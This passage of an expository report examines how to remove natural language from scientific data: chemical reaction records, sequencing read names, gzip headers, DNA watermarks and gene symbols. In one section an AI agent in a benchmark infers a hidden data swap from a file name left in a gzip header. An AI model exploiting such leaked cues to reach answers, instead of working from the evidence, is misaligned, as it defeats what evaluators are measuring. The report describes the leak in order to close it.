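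### One reaction, before and after

The record below and the codes in its last column are invented, but the record follows the schema and takes that label and the solvent entry from Coley. Acetyl chloride reacts with benzyl alcohol to give benzyl acetate, and triethylamine neutralizes the acid that forms.

| Part of the record | Original value | After stripping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label of the first input | alcohol in THF | I1 |
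| Alcohol, SMILES | OCc1ccccc1 | OCc1ccccc1 |
| Alcohol, name | benzyl alcohol | – |
| Alcohol, amount | 0.1 millimoles | 0.1 millimoles |
| Solvent, SMILES | C1CCCO1 | C1CCCO1 |
| Solvent, name | THF | – |
| Solvent, volume | 125 microlitres | 125 microlitres |
| Solvent, preparation (fixed list) | dried | P1 |
| Other inputs, SMILES | CC(=O)Cl and CCN(CC)CC | CC(=O)Cl and CCN(CC)CC |
| Temperature | 0 °C | 0 °C |
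| Conditions change during the reaction | true | true |
| Details of the conditions | on ice for 10 minutes, then warmed to room temperature over 3 hours | – |
| Workup step (fixed list) | extraction | W1 |
| Layer kept after extraction | organic | – |
| Product, SMILES | CC(=O)OCc1ccccc1 | CC(=O)OCc1ccccc1 |
| Yield | 85% | 85% |
| Procedure | the whole experiment in prose | – |

Most of the chemistry is preserved, and the names were redundant. The amounts and the temperature still have units, which are words of a sort. The serious loss is the change in temperature. The Open Reaction Database documentation discusses a procedure much like this one, in which a chemist mixes the ingredients on ice and then lets them warm up over several hours. According to the documentation, the structured field can hold only one value, so it must record either 0 °C or room temperature, and only the free text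 describes the change.

The stripped record therefore describes a reaction that ran at 0 °C from start to finish. This is worse than a missing value because 0 °C looks plausible. The flag for changing conditions survives and shows that the temperature is incomplete, so a developer could discard it wherever the flag is set. This works only if chemists, or the software that imported their work, set the flag.

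The extraction has a similar gap. After a chemist shakes the mixture with water and an organic solvent, the liquid separates into two layers, and the product is usually in only one. The schema has a field for which layer to keep, but the field is free text. A model could probably learn to guess the layer from the product's structure, but it couldn't guess a warming schedule as easily.

The data were already weak on reaction conditions before these losses. *The Catechol Benchmark* cites work on ORDerly, a tool that cleans ORD data for machine learning, which found that inconsistencies in the data prevent good predictions of yield. Other researchers found much the same with the patent reactions, and pointed out that temperature, concentration and duration all strongly affect yield. Removing the natural language should do little harm to models that predict which product forms, but more to models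 that predict yield.

One could preserve the warming schedule by adding a structured list of times and temperatures to the schema, but someone would have to read the prose to fill it in. Software has already had to parse a great deal of prose for the patent reactions.

### Reactions read out of patents

The largest open set of reactions is called USPTO, after the US patent office. It contains 3,305,795 reactions from 9 million patents and applications published between 1976 and 2016, according to Depth-First's *The NextMove Patent Reaction Dataset* (2019). Software extracted the reactions from these documents. It grew out of Lowe's doctoral thesis, *Extraction of chemical structures and reactions from the literature* (2012).

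Chemical patents describe experiments in paragraphs, with sentences like "to a solution of A (5 g) in B was added C". The software has to find the names and quantities, match each quantity to its chemical, and identify each chemical's role. *Extraction of reactions from patents using grammars* (Lowe and Mayfield, 2020) describes a later version, in which one program recognises the chemicals and quantities, and a grammar of typical phrases then determines how they relate. Another program, Lowe's OPSIN, turns systematic chemical names into structures. It splits a name into meaningful pieces, parses them much like a sentence, and builds the molecule from the result.

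*Mining chemical information from open patents* (Jessop, Adams and Murray-Rust, 2011) gives an idea of how often such software misreads a patent. It describes PatentEye, a related system from Cambridge, which extracted 4,444 reactions from ten weeks of European patents. PatentEye identified the product correctly 92% of the time. For the identity and amount of the starting materials, its precision (the share of its answers that were right) was 78% and its recall (the share of the right answers that it found) was 64%. The USPTO software is newer and probably better, so these figures can't be assumed to apply to it.

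The errors persist in recent collections. *FREA* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can recognise feasible reactions, started from ORDerly's cleaned data but still had to screen for strings that didn't parse, reactions whose product was also listed as a starting material, and products with more atoms of some heavy element than had gone in. An error of the last kind usually means that a starting material is missing from the record. The final set has 877,906 reactions. A program can make all of these checks without reading any English, but it can't find a plausible mistake, such as the wrong solvent.

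In a patent reaction record, the procedure field copies the patent's text, and the SMILES field holds a program's interpretation of that text. Removing the procedure removes the English but keeps the interpretation, so a schema may not fully separate data from language. The interpretation seems nearly harmless with respect to human models, because it contains structures and quantities but no trace of how the writer phrased them. The scientific concern is greater, since a model can learn patent writers' habits as if they were chemistry. If writers tend not to mention an obvious solvent, a model may learn that the reaction works without one.

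### Names that won't become structures

Removing chemical names requires structures to replace them. The simplest obstacle is that one substance has many names. The data for *ReactXT* (2024), a model trained on reactions together with text, included water as "H2O", "pure water" and "water (aq.)". Its developers looked up the names in PubChem, a public database of chemicals, and merged those with the same SMILES string.

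The software cannot resolve other names at all. *Holistic chemical evaluation reveals pitfalls in reaction prediction models* (2023) describes how the developers of CHORISO, a set of 2,224,239 reactions, resolved the chemical names in journal data. They tried OPSIN first, then PubChem, and corrected the remaining failures by hand, from the most common name to the rarest, until they had what they call a "quasi-complete" dictionary. Working in that order saves the most reactions per hour, but any names left over are likely to belong to unusual chemicals. A developer who drops unresolved names therefore loses unfamiliar chemistry first, much as dropping the notes from sequence records does the most harm to new discoveries.

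A newer method is to ask a language model. The system in *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025) looks up the name of a reagent or solvent in a list of common abbreviations, then in PubChem, then tries OPSIN. If these fail, a language model proposes a structure, which the system accepts if the chemistry toolkit RDKit can parse it. A string that parses describes a possible molecule, but not necessarily the one the chemist used. A developer who wants data free of language should probably reject such entries, or at least require a field that records where each structure came from. Otherwise, a guess by a model trained on human text is indistinguishable from a looked-up structure.

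A successful conversion can still lose information. Certain catalysts exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that differ only in how the molecule twists around a bond. SMILES can't represent this kind of handedness, according to the CHORISO developers. The two forms of BINAP, a molecule that chemists attach to metal catalysts, therefore get the same string, although they favour mirror-image products. The only difference in the record is the "(R)" or "(S)" at the start of the name. A program that keeps the SMILES and drops the name merges the two forms, so a model would receive examples in which identical ingredients give opposite results.

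### Reactions named after people

Chemists often name a type of reaction after whoever discovered or developed it. The Suzuki coupling, which uses palladium to join two carbon fragments, is named after Akira Suzuki. Classification software, most often the commercial program NameRXN, adds names like this to the databases. *Mapping the Space of Chemical Reactions Using Attention-Based Neural Networks* (2020) used 2.6 million reactions that NameRXN had sorted into roughly 1,000 named types, grouped into broader categories. The program is still in use, and *OPRD-Imp* (2026), a dataset of impurities and side products from drug synthesis, has a field for its labels.

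A surname in a label contains no information about how people think, so it does little to help a model learn about humans. Like a gene name, though, it would link the record to the literature if the model were later trained on any chemistry text.

These labels are among the easiest pieces of language to remove. NameRXN assigns them by applying fixed rules to the structures, and *OPRD-Imp* stores the exact SMILES string that produced each label, so the record still contains everything the program used to choose it. Removing the labels does lose the chemists' judgement about which reactions belong together. A developer who still wants classes can use USPTO 1k TPL, a set that *Mapping the Space of Chemical Reactions* also introduced. Its classes come from matching the atoms of each product to the atoms of the starting materials and extracting the pattern of change, so they don't need to be named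 after chemists.

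## Text that field removal does not reach

Field-level stripping works on values, so even a program that handles every value correctly would leave behind the words people put in the names of fields and files. It would also leave the words that a few people have put in the DNA itself.

### Names of fields and reads

GenBank's schema fixes the field names, so a program can replace /organism and the rest with numbers without losing information. Other formats let the depositor choose the names. For example, single-cell datasets often come as h5ad files, which include a table describing the cells, and whoever prepared the data named its columns. The files that Zhang and Li gave their AI agents have columns called "Disease group", "MUTATION.GROUP" and "activity_python_binary_crp". The last apparently shows whether a patient's disease was active, as computed in Python from CRP, a blood marker of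 inflammation.

No one can write a keep-list that covers names like these in advance. A program can instead number the columns and check each one's values, keeping numbers and recoding text. But the name was often the only record of what the column measured, so without it a reader may not be able to tell whether numbers between 20 and 80 are ages or temperatures.

Sequencing machines raise a smaller problem. They produce millions of short stretches of DNA, called reads, and the usual file format names each one. On the common Illumina machines, the name lists the instrument, the run and the fragment's position on the slide. It contains few words, but the instrument's identifier can point to a particular laboratory. The program should renumber the reads consistently rather than delete the names, because two reads from opposite ends of one fragment share a name. Renumbering loses the position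 on the slide, which some software uses to spot fragments that the machine counted twice.

### A file name in a gzip header

Zhang and Li needed versions of each dataset that differed only in one piece of evidence. In some versions, they swapped the values of two genes so that the data supported a different answer, then checked whether the agents followed the data. During development, one agent inferred a swap from a file name stored in a gzip header.

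Gzip is a common compression format. Deutsch (1996), in *GZIP file format specification version 4.3*, reserved space at the start of each file for a time stamp, the original file name and a comment "only intended for human consumption". The name and the comment are optional, but some software adds the name without asking. blog.8-p.info (2020) shows what the default settings on a Mac produced for a file called "hello":

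| Bytes in the header | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 1f 8b | this is a gzip file |
| 08 | the compression method |
| 08 | a file name follows |
| 36 bc c9 5f | 4 December 2020, 04:33:58 UTC |
| 00 | no details about the compression |
| 03 | the operating system is Unix |
| 68 65 6c 6c 6f 00 | "hello", and a zero to end the name |

The file was empty, so its name was the only text in the archive. Renaming the archive wouldn't have removed that name, because it is stored in the header, which renaming doesn't change.

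Software that decompresses a file normally discards the header, so the name would not reach a model trained on the decompressed records or a program that removes fields from them. The leak matters mainly for agents that can open the files themselves, as Zhang and Li's could.

### Rewriting every file

To fix this, they passed every file through one program, a *canonical writer*, before an agent saw it. The program rewrites compressed tables with uniform headers that contain a zero time stamp and the file's current name. It also drops stored analysis results, such as the summaries of each gene in the h5ad files, which would still have shown the original values after a swap. Unedited datasets go through the writer too, because otherwise the traces of rewriting would reveal which datasets had been edited.

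Zhang and Li's file writer only had to make the versions look alike, so it keeps the descriptions of the cells and the benchmark's own file names. To remove language, a developer should use a stricter writer that builds each output file from scratch, copies in only the values on the keep-list, numbers the files and columns, and puts no names or comments in the header.

The developer can easily test this by copying the input, changing the file names, column names and comments in the copy, and running both versions through the writer. The two outputs should be byte-for-byte identical. If they differ, some of the wording has influenced the result.

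The test would catch alphabetical order. If a program replaces gene names with codes but leaves the rows sorted by the old names, each row's position reveals roughly how its name began. The order of deposit reveals less, but records from one project tend to sit together, so it shows what people chose to study as a group. The writer can remove both by shuffling the rows, as long as it applies the same shuffle to every table that refers to those rows. It should also renumber any codes that follow the old order.

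When Zhang and Li shuffled the cells and genes in the single-cell files and gave the cells and donors new codes, the Claude agents' answers agreed with their earlier ones 98% of the time, the same rate as when the agents reran the unchanged files. On four synthetic genetics problems, Claude Opus 5.5 always repeated its answer on the unchanged files, but gave the same answer only 58% of the time after Zhang and Li shuffled the lines. The 58% comes from a dozen runs, so the drop may mean little. Still, the order of lines is sometimes part of the data, as in a series of readings with no time column, and a developer would have to exempt such tables from shuffling.

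### Names and quotations in a bacterium's DNA

The canonical writer copies the sequence field unchanged, and people have put text in sequences too. *Creation of a Bacterial Cell Controlled by a Chemically Synthesized Genome* (Gibson, Glass and colleagues, 2010) describes building the genome of the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* from chemically made DNA and transplanting it into a cell of a related species. The researchers added four *watermarks*, each between 1,081 and 1,246 letters long, to distinguish their genome, JCVI-syn1.0, from the natural one. They put the watermarks where experiments or predictions suggested that foreign DNA wouldn't harm the cell. The sequence in GenBank includes the watermarks.

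The watermarks use a code in which three DNA letters stand for one typed character. With four DNA letters there are 4³ = 64 possible triplets, enough for capitals, digits and punctuation. Hutchison, Montague and Smith (2020), in *Encoding text into nucleic acid sequences*, a patent on the method, give the full table. Near the start of the first watermark, as Gibson and colleagues printed it, are the letters TTTCTATAGCTGTAC:

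| Triplet | TTT | CTA | TAG | CTG | TAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character in the code | C | R | A | I | G |
| Meaning to a cell | phenylalanine | leucine | stop | leucine | tyrosine |

The last row matters because cells also read DNA in triplets. Most triplets specify an amino acid to add to a protein, and three usually signal the end of the protein. To keep cells from making proteins out of their text, Hutchison and colleagues assigned the stop triplets to A, E and T, which are among the most frequent letters in English. They gave the usual start triplet to the asterisk. A cell that began to build a protein at "CRAIG" would add two amino acids and stop at the A.

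A blog post, *Using Arc to decode Venter's secret DNA watermark* (2010), gives nearly all of the decoded text. The text contains the alphabet in order, 46 names, quotations attributed to James Joyce and Richard Feynman, a third quotation without an author, and a small web page with a request for whoever cracks the code to send an email.

The institute had used a simpler method on an earlier synthetic genome in 2008, choosing DNA that translates to amino acids whose one-letter codes spell words. Guinness World Records' *First synthetic genome to contain secret coded messages* lists the results, among them CRAIGVENTER, HAMSMITH and VENTERINSTITVTE, spelled with a V because no amino acid has the letter U. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Genomic markers on synthetic genomes*, attribute this method to the 2010 genome as well, but that doesn't fit the table above, where the DNA for "CRAIG"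 translates to F, L and then a stop codon.

### Words that arise by chance

Natural proteins spell words as well. If all 20 amino acids were equally common, a given word of *n* letters would start at any given position with probability 1/20ⁿ. For five letters that is one in 3.2 million. Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that curators have reviewed, contains roughly 200 million amino acids, so one would expect these numbers of matches:

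| Letters in the word | One match expected per | Matches expected in Swiss-Prot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8,000 positions | 25,000 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | about 60 |
| 7 | 1.28 billion | 0.16 |
| 9 | 512 billion | 0.0004 |

In real proteins, leucine (L) makes up about a tenth of the amino acids and tryptophan (W) about a hundredth, so words with many Ls turn up more often than the table indicates and words with a W less often.

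The last row of the table is for one particular word, but a dictionary has thousands. *Price's Protein Puzzle* (2019), on the blog What You're Doing Is Rather Desperate, reports a search of Swiss-Prot for every word of eight or more letters in a list of 370,099. It found 206 words of eight letters, including DISASTER and VILLAINY, ten of nine letters, including HACIENDAS and CHAPSTICK, and none longer. If about 20,000 of the nine-letter words on the list use only the 20 letters that stand for amino acids, the table gives an expected eight matches, close to the ten found. What You're Doing Is Rather Desperate (2023) reports that a repeat of the search on a newer version of the database found no further nine-letter words.

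A spelling check on protein sequences would therefore be useless for short words. It would flag thousands of natural proteins and delete good data.

### Telling deliberate text from chance

HAMSMITH has eight letters, like DISASTER, but is far stronger evidence because somebody looking for signatures would have it on a short list before starting. The 2008 genome had 582,970 base pairs, so a word could start at about 1.17 million places, counting both strands. A given eight-letter word should appear by chance in about one such genome in 22,000.

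In the 2010 code, each character is written as one of 64 possible triplets, so "CRAIG VENTER", with its space, has a one in 64¹² chance (about one in 5 × 10²¹) of appearing by accident at any given position. No sequence database is nearly large enough to make such a match likely. Hutchison and colleagues describe a search that divides the sequence into triplets starting from the first, second and third letter, decodes all three versions, and looks for the known text. A program should also search the opposite strand and tolerate a few errors, since living cells mutate. Zimmer (2008), in *The Genome As Word Puzzle*, compared such signatures to graffiti that wears away.

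Someone who can guess a phrase can find text without knowing the code. The blogger who decoded the watermarks knew some of the quotations from press coverage and searched for a place where the triplets repeated in the same pattern as the characters in "LIFE OUT OF LIFE". Eight of the phrase's 16 characters repeat an earlier one, so random triplets would fit the pattern about once in 64⁸ attempts, or 280 trillion. The phrase fitted in the second watermark and gave eight entries of the code table.

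Without a phrase to guess, one can look for text by counting triplets. The decoded part of the second watermark has 291 of them. The triplet for a space appears 41 times, and the three stop triplets make up 21%, against 5% if all triplets were equally common. Two triplets picked at random match 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for evenly mixed DNA. This match rate is weaker evidence of text than it seems, because DNA that is three quarters A and T, as in some bacteria, would reach about 3% without any text, and natural repeats can go higher. OpenWetWare's *Vocabulary analysis* describes a similar problem with a program that finds words in English text by their statistics. The program also found many word-like strings in proteins, some of which evolution has preserved in distant relatives.

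Counting is therefore best for finding suspicious stretches, which can then be compared with the genomes of related organisms. If a genome matches its natural relative almost perfectly except for a thousand letters in the middle that match nothing, those letters probably didn't evolve there.

### What removing synthetic sequences would cost

The simplest rule would be to leave out everything synthetic. A program could do this without examining any DNA, because GenBank gives synthetic sequences their own division code, SYN. But the rule would also remove evidence about changes that haven't occurred naturally. Zhao and colleagues describe a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in which researchers replaced 18,218 triplets with synonyms, so that its genome uses only 61 of the usual 64. They also describe a synthetic yeast chromosome that impaired the cells' growth. Researchers traced the problem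 to one gene, *PRE4*, whose DNA sequence the designers had changed without altering the protein it encodes. Natural genomes are the ones evolution kept, so a model trained only on them gets few direct examples of what happens when someone changes a genome on purpose.

Masking the watermarks removes much less data. In JCVI-syn1.0 they total 4,658 letters, 0.4% of the genome. A program can overwrite them with N, the standard symbol for an unknown DNA letter, which keeps every gene in the same position.

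Even that may be unnecessary for a model that never reads prose. The four watermarks hold about a thousand characters, mostly names, in a code that the model has no reason to connect with language. The model might still memorise them. Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, planted marked sequences in the training data of four DNA models, repeating some more than others, and found measurable memorisation in all four. A model that had memorised a watermark and later trained on ordinary text could in principle decode it, since the decoding table is public. It would learn only a list of scientists and a few quotations that it could have read anywhere. Masking known watermarks takes so little work that a developer may as well do it, but searching for unknown ones would be hard to justify unless someone had planted text on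 a much larger scale.

A search for messages hidden in DNA could also fail. In *Embedding Permanent Watermarks in Synthetic Genes*, Liss, Daubert and colleagues (2012) hid messages inside working genes. Most amino acids have several synonymous triplets, and the choice among them can represent a 0 or a 1. At six binary digits per character, the word GENE takes 24 such choices. The protein stays the same, and the method accounts for which synonyms the host organism usually prefers, so a search may find no foreign stretch and no obvious excess of any triplet.

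A developer could erase these messages by rewriting every gene with one standard triplet per amino acid. That would also erase the natural preferences among synonymous triplets, which affect how much protein a cell makes. If the model needs only protein sequences, these messages are not a problem, because a protein sequence doesn't record which synonymous triplets the gene used.

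## Gene symbols that are words

Deliberate text in DNA is rare, but almost every studied gene has a name that somebody made up. Databases mostly use a short form of the name, the gene's *symbol*. In a table of gene activity, the symbol may be the only label that distinguishes the rows, so a program can't simply delete it. How much language remains in the symbols depends on the species, because each community of geneticists has its own naming customs.

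### Who names genes

Fruit fly geneticists have the most freedom. In 1910, Thomas Hunt Morgan found a fly with white eyes and named it *white*, as Moorhouse (2005) recounts in *The Evolution of Gene Nomenclature*. A working *white* gene helps to give flies their normal red eyes, so the name describes what goes wrong when the gene is broken. Many later fly names follow the same pattern. Under FlyBase's *Nomenclature*, the rules of the main fly database, the first name to appear in a peer-reviewed research paper normally becomes the official one. The name can be a whole phrase, but it should allude to the gene's function, the effect of a mutation or some other relevant characteristic, and it must be inoffensive. It begins in lower case if it first described a recessive mutation, one that shows only when a fly inherits it from both parents.

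Yeast geneticists name genes with three letters and a number. The letters usually abbreviate a phrase, such as ADE for "adenine biosynthesis" or CDC for "cell division cycle", according to SGD (2021), the yeast genome database. Yeast genes also have systematic names based on position. *Uncovering trends in gene naming* (Seringhaus, Cayting and Gerstein, 2008) explains one of these, YAL042W. Y stands for yeast, A for the first chromosome, L for the left arm, 042 for the gene's place in the sequence and W for the "Watson" strand of the DNA, named after James Watson.

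Genes in the gut bacterium *E. coli* have short codes, such as *lacZ*, like those of yeast genes. Genes in another bacterium, *Haemophilus influenzae*, have little more than serial numbers.

Researchers propose symbols for human genes to the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which approves one for each gene. *Genenames.org* (Seal, Braschi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the committee had approved 44,476 symbols by September 2025, including 19,294 for protein-coding genes. Related committees routinely copy human symbols to the matching genes of other vertebrates, so a word in a human symbol can also appear in records about cows.

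### A classification of odd names

Seringhaus and colleagues collected over 100 names with a meaning outside biology and sorted them into four classes with 11 subclasses. They picked odd names, partly from websites about funny gene names, so the collection doesn't show how common each class is. The table's last column, which isn't part of their scheme, lists what an English-speaking reader could learn from the name.

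| Class and subclass | Example | Origin of the name | Tells a reader about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit meaning, scientific | SEMA5A (human) | parts of the protein, including a "sema" domain | the gene |
| Explicit meaning, literal | *drop dead* (fly) | mutants' brains deteriorate and they soon die | the gene |
| Explicit meaning, embedded | *malvolio* (fly) | the gene affects taste, and Shakespeare's Malvolio tastes "with distempered appetite" | the gene and people |
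| Explicit meaning, embedded | *tribbles* (fly) | cells multiply uncontrollably, like the *Star Trek* creatures | the gene and people |
| No explicit meaning, no apparent reason | *yippee* (fly) | a graduate student's reaction to cloning the gene | people |
| No explicit meaning, irrelevant acronym | *ring* (fly) | "really interesting new gene" | people |
| No explicit meaning, outside pressure | *kuzbanian* (fly) | mutants grow too many bristles, like a hairy Muppet species, respelled to avoid infringing copyright | the gene and people |
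| Transferred system, relations kept | *superman* and *kryptonite* (thale cress) | a *kryptonite* mutation suppresses *superman* | both genes and people |
| Transferred system, relations lost | *arleekin*, *valient* and *tungus* (fly) | genes that affect long-term memory, named after Pavlov's dogs | a group of genes and people |
| Problematic, clash | PKD1 (human) and *lov-1* (worm) | related genes with unrelated names | neither, as regards the relation |
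| Problematic, confusion | MT-1 (human) | one label for at least 11 genes | neither, until someone says which gene |
| Problematic, defunct | BAF45 and BAF47 (mouse) | one gene, two estimates of its protein's weight | the gene, unreliably |

Names with embedded meaning are the most awkward for someone trying to separate data from language. *Tribbles* describes its gene well, but only for a reader who knows the television series, and the name is also evidence that the biologists who chose it watched the series. The 32 Pavlov names have meaning only as a set, and nothing about *tungus* indicates how its gene differs from the other 31.

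The names *Superman* and *kryptonite* encode the result of an experiment. A model trained on text about the comics could guess from the names that one gene counteracts the other, without any plant data, much as Zhang and Li's agents chose PECAM1 from memory after its data were gone. A model trained without prose couldn't, because the spellings don't show how the two genes are related. It could learn more from similar names, such as AXL1 and AXL2 in yeast. HGNC deliberately gives related genes similar symbols, such as KLF1, KLF2 and KLF3.

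Seringhaus and colleagues also compared four species. They searched for each gene name on the web with Yahoo!, as a measure of cultural impact, and in PubMed, the index of biomedical papers, as a measure of scientific impact. They expected more web hits for species whose researchers had more freedom over names, with the fly getting the most. The *H. influenzae* names got virtually no web hits, and Seringhaus and colleagues left them off the plot. Web hits are a crude measure because they don't distinguish between English words chosen as gene names and codes that happen to match English words.

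Still, the paper ends by defending silly names because they "reflect our essential humanity". A developer trying to avoid human models would count that against the names.

### The human committee's rules

Under the 2020 *Guidelines for Human Gene Nomenclature*, by Bruford, Braschi and colleagues, a human gene symbol must be unique, start with a letter and, with a few exceptions, contain only capital letters and digits. It must not be offensive, and it should not spell a proper name or a common word. These are recommendations, and some older symbols that break them are still official.

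The committee has two practical reasons to avoid words, and neither is to keep language out of data. The first is that patients will hear the names. According to EMBL-EBI, the institute that hosted the committee at the time, researchers can't name a human gene after a person or a fictional character, and the committee has had to review proposals and aliases such as Pokemon and *lunatic fringe*. The second is that words make it hard to search for papers about a gene. *A short guide to long non-coding RNA gene nomenclature* reports that a PubMed search for "AIR", the name under which one gene was first published, returned more than 220,000 unrelated papers, while a search for the approved symbol, AIRN, returned only the ten about the gene.

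Adding one letter solves the search problem but leaves most of the word in place. The same is true of several other changes:

| Earlier symbol | Approved symbol | Reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIR | AIRN | common word |
| WARS | WARS1 | common word |
| SEPT1 | SEPTIN1 | Microsoft Excel turned it into a date |
| DOPEY1 | DOP1A | pejorative |
| FTS ("fused toes") | AKTIP ("AKT interacting protein") | described a mouse mutant |
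| CASC4 ("cancer susceptibility candidate 4") | GOLM2 ("golgi membrane protein 2") | named after a disease |
| C20orf27 ("chromosome 20 open reading frame 27") | ADISSP ("adipose secreted signaling protein") | placeholder |

Sometimes the committee changes the full name and keeps the symbol. HGNC's *New Guidelines 2020* (2020) explains that the human gene HECA took its name from the fly gene *headcase*. Its full name is now "hdc homolog, cell cycle regulator", which drops the insulting word but keeps its abbreviation, "hdc".

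The last row of the table matters most for stripping because the old symbol contained almost no language and the new one does. C20orf27 gave the gene's chromosome and a serial number, whereas ADISSP abbreviates a description of what the protein does. The committee wants to replace all such placeholders, and Seal and colleagues count only 427 left among the protein-coding genes. The committee has also marked 3,581 genes as "stable", meaning that it doesn't expect to change their symbols again. Later releases of a dataset that keeps human gene symbols will therefore contain more descriptions of function than earlier ones.

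Fly geneticists have begun to revise their names too. A committee found relatively few potentially offensive names, all connected with ethnicity or disability (FlyBase, 2024). It recommended renaming *dunce* to Phosphodiesterase 4, after the enzyme the gene encodes, and calling a well-known mutant version Pde4[dnc-1], so that researchers would recognise the old name. It suggested replacing the name *midget* with the gene's existing symbol, *mgt*, and keeping *Deformed* with a note about the controversy.

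### How many symbols match English words

Tuason, Chen and colleagues (2004), in *Biological Nomenclatures*, compared the official symbols of four species with a list of 74,550 English words:

| Species | Symbols | Matches | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit fly | 43,394 | 731 | 1.68% |
| Mouse | 19,175 | 307 | 1.60% |
| Yeast | 5,117 | 3 | 0.06% |
| Worm | 3,221 | 0 | 0% |

The mouse figure is surprisingly close to the fly's, since mouse geneticists use short codes rather than phrases. Much of the mouse figure could be due to chance. Scrabble dictionaries list roughly 1,000 three-letter words, out of 26³ = 17,576 possible strings, so a random three-letter symbol would spell a word about 6% of the time. For four letters, with roughly 4,000 words, the chance is just under 1%. The human symbol CAST, for example, is short for calpastatin and is unrelated to the English word.

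Yeast symbols don't match English words because they end in a number. ACT1, for actin, begins with *act* but isn't counted. The count also misses phrases. Fundel and Zimmer (2006), in *Gene and protein nomenclature in public databases*, included synonyms in a similar comparison and found matches for up to 2.4% of fly names, 2,208 in all, against at most 0.3% for yeast. One match was *We*, the official symbol of a fly gene called *Washed eye*. The full name *Washed eye* and the name *legless* didn't match because the word list contained only their parts.

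A dictionary check flags CAST, though it isn't really a word, and misses HECA, which abbreviates one. The check is much better at measuring a problem for search engines, which is considerable, than at measuring language residue. *Getting Started in Text Mining* points out that "fat" is a name, symbol or alias for genes in humans, mice, flies, chickens and several other species, and lists two human genes that have used it.

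### Room for wordplay

A symbol needs to carry only enough information to pick out one gene. Choosing one of *n* things takes log₂ *n* bits, so choosing one of about 19,000 human protein-coding genes takes 14.2 bits. A string of five characters, each one of 26 letters or 10 digits, can carry 5 × log₂ 36 = 25.8 bits. The extra 11.6 bits leave about 3,200 possible strings for every gene, so whoever names a gene can choose one that spells a word.

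The same calculation gives a rough idea of what the naming rules allow in other species, assuming about 6,000 genes in yeast and 14,000 protein-coding genes in the fly.

| Format | Possible strings | Capacity | Needed to pick a gene | Left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yeast: three letters and a digit from 1 to 9 | 158,184 | 17.3 bits | 12.6 bits | 4.7 bits |
| Human: five letters or digits | 60.5 million | 25.8 bits | 14.2 bits | 11.6 bits |
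| Fly: nine letters or spaces, as in *drop dead* | 7.6 trillion | 42.8 bits | 13.8 bits | 29.0 bits |

These are upper limits. HGNC's rule that a symbol must start with a letter reduces the capacity by about half a bit, and the shared letters in KLF1 and KLF2 use some of the spare capacity to show that the genes are related. But the human format is much longer than it has to be. Three characters allow 46,656 strings, which would be enough for all 44,476 approved symbols if some could start with a digit.

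However, a list of 19,000 five-character symbols can hold at most 61 kilobytes, no matter how many records repeat them. That is far too little to teach a model much about people directly. The connection from a symbol to the literature on its gene is still the greater concern.

### What language models make of symbols and codes

Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, tested how well language models make this connection. They used three vocabularies. Two have opaque identifiers: the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), which lists signs and symptoms of disease, and the part of the Gene Ontology (GO) that lists locations in a cell. Tremor is HP:0001337 in HPO, and the nucleus is GO:0005634 in GO. The third vocabulary pairs protein names with human gene symbols, such as "tumor protein p53" with TP53.

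They asked each model for the identifier for a given name and the name for a given identifier, and counted only exact matches as correct. The models were GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and the 8-billion and 70-billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. They also fine-tuned the smaller Llama, training it further on a small set of examples. For each vocabulary, they chose 200 pairs, spread evenly from common identifiers to rare ones, and wrote five versions of the question for each pair. They fine-tuned a separate model for each vocabulary and direction, six in all.

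The percentages of correct answers were:

| Question | Llama 8B | Llama 8B, fine-tuned | Llama 70B | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPO code → term | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| HPO term → code | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 8.8 |
| GO code → term | 0.5 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 18.4 |
| GO term → code | 2.4 | 9.8 | 17.5 | 35.6 |
| Gene symbol → protein name | 22.8 | 32.6 | 51.6 | 59.7 |
| Protein name → gene symbol | 73.7 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 95.3 |

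GPT-4o could name the protein for most gene symbols but the symptom for only one HPO code in 500. Newer models would probably do better, and an agent with web access could look up any of these codes.

All the models did better when they started from the name. For gene symbols, this might be because abbreviating "superoxide dismutase 1" to SOD1 is easier than working out what SOD1 stands for. But the same pattern appears with GO codes, which don't abbreviate anything. Pericharla and colleagues suggest that it arises because scientific papers usually give a term before its code, and models learn to predict what comes next.

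The main finding concerns pairs that the researchers left out of the fine-tuning. This table gives the percentage correct before and after fine-tuning, worked out from the gains and losses they report:

| Question | Pairs used in fine-tuning | Unseen pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HPO code → term | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| HPO term → code | 0.5 → 3.0 | 0.5 → 0.6 |
| GO code → term | 0.5 → 33.5 | 0.6 → 0.4 |
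| GO term → code | 2.5 → 79.5 | 2.4 → 1.3 |
| Gene symbol → protein name | 26.0 → 70.5 | 22.7 → 30.6 |
| Protein name → gene symbol | 71.0 → 93.5 | 73.8 → 76.2 |

The model memorised many GO codes, but this didn't help with codes it hadn't been trained on. The training carried over to unseen pairs only for gene symbols. The headline figure of 13.9% overstates this effect because it counts only the unseen symbols that the model newly got right. The model also got 6.0% wrong that it had previously got right, so the net gain was 7.9 percentage points. In the other direction, the net gain was only 2.4 points.

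To explain the difference, Pericharla and colleagues compared Llama's *embeddings* of each name and identifier, which are the lists of numbers the model uses to represent text. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. A protein name and its own gene symbol had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.48 for the same name and other genes' symbols. For HPO and GO, the difference was zero. With 200 pairs, the gene result is very unlikely to be chance, but individual scores had standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.08, so the matched and unmatched pairs overlap heavily.

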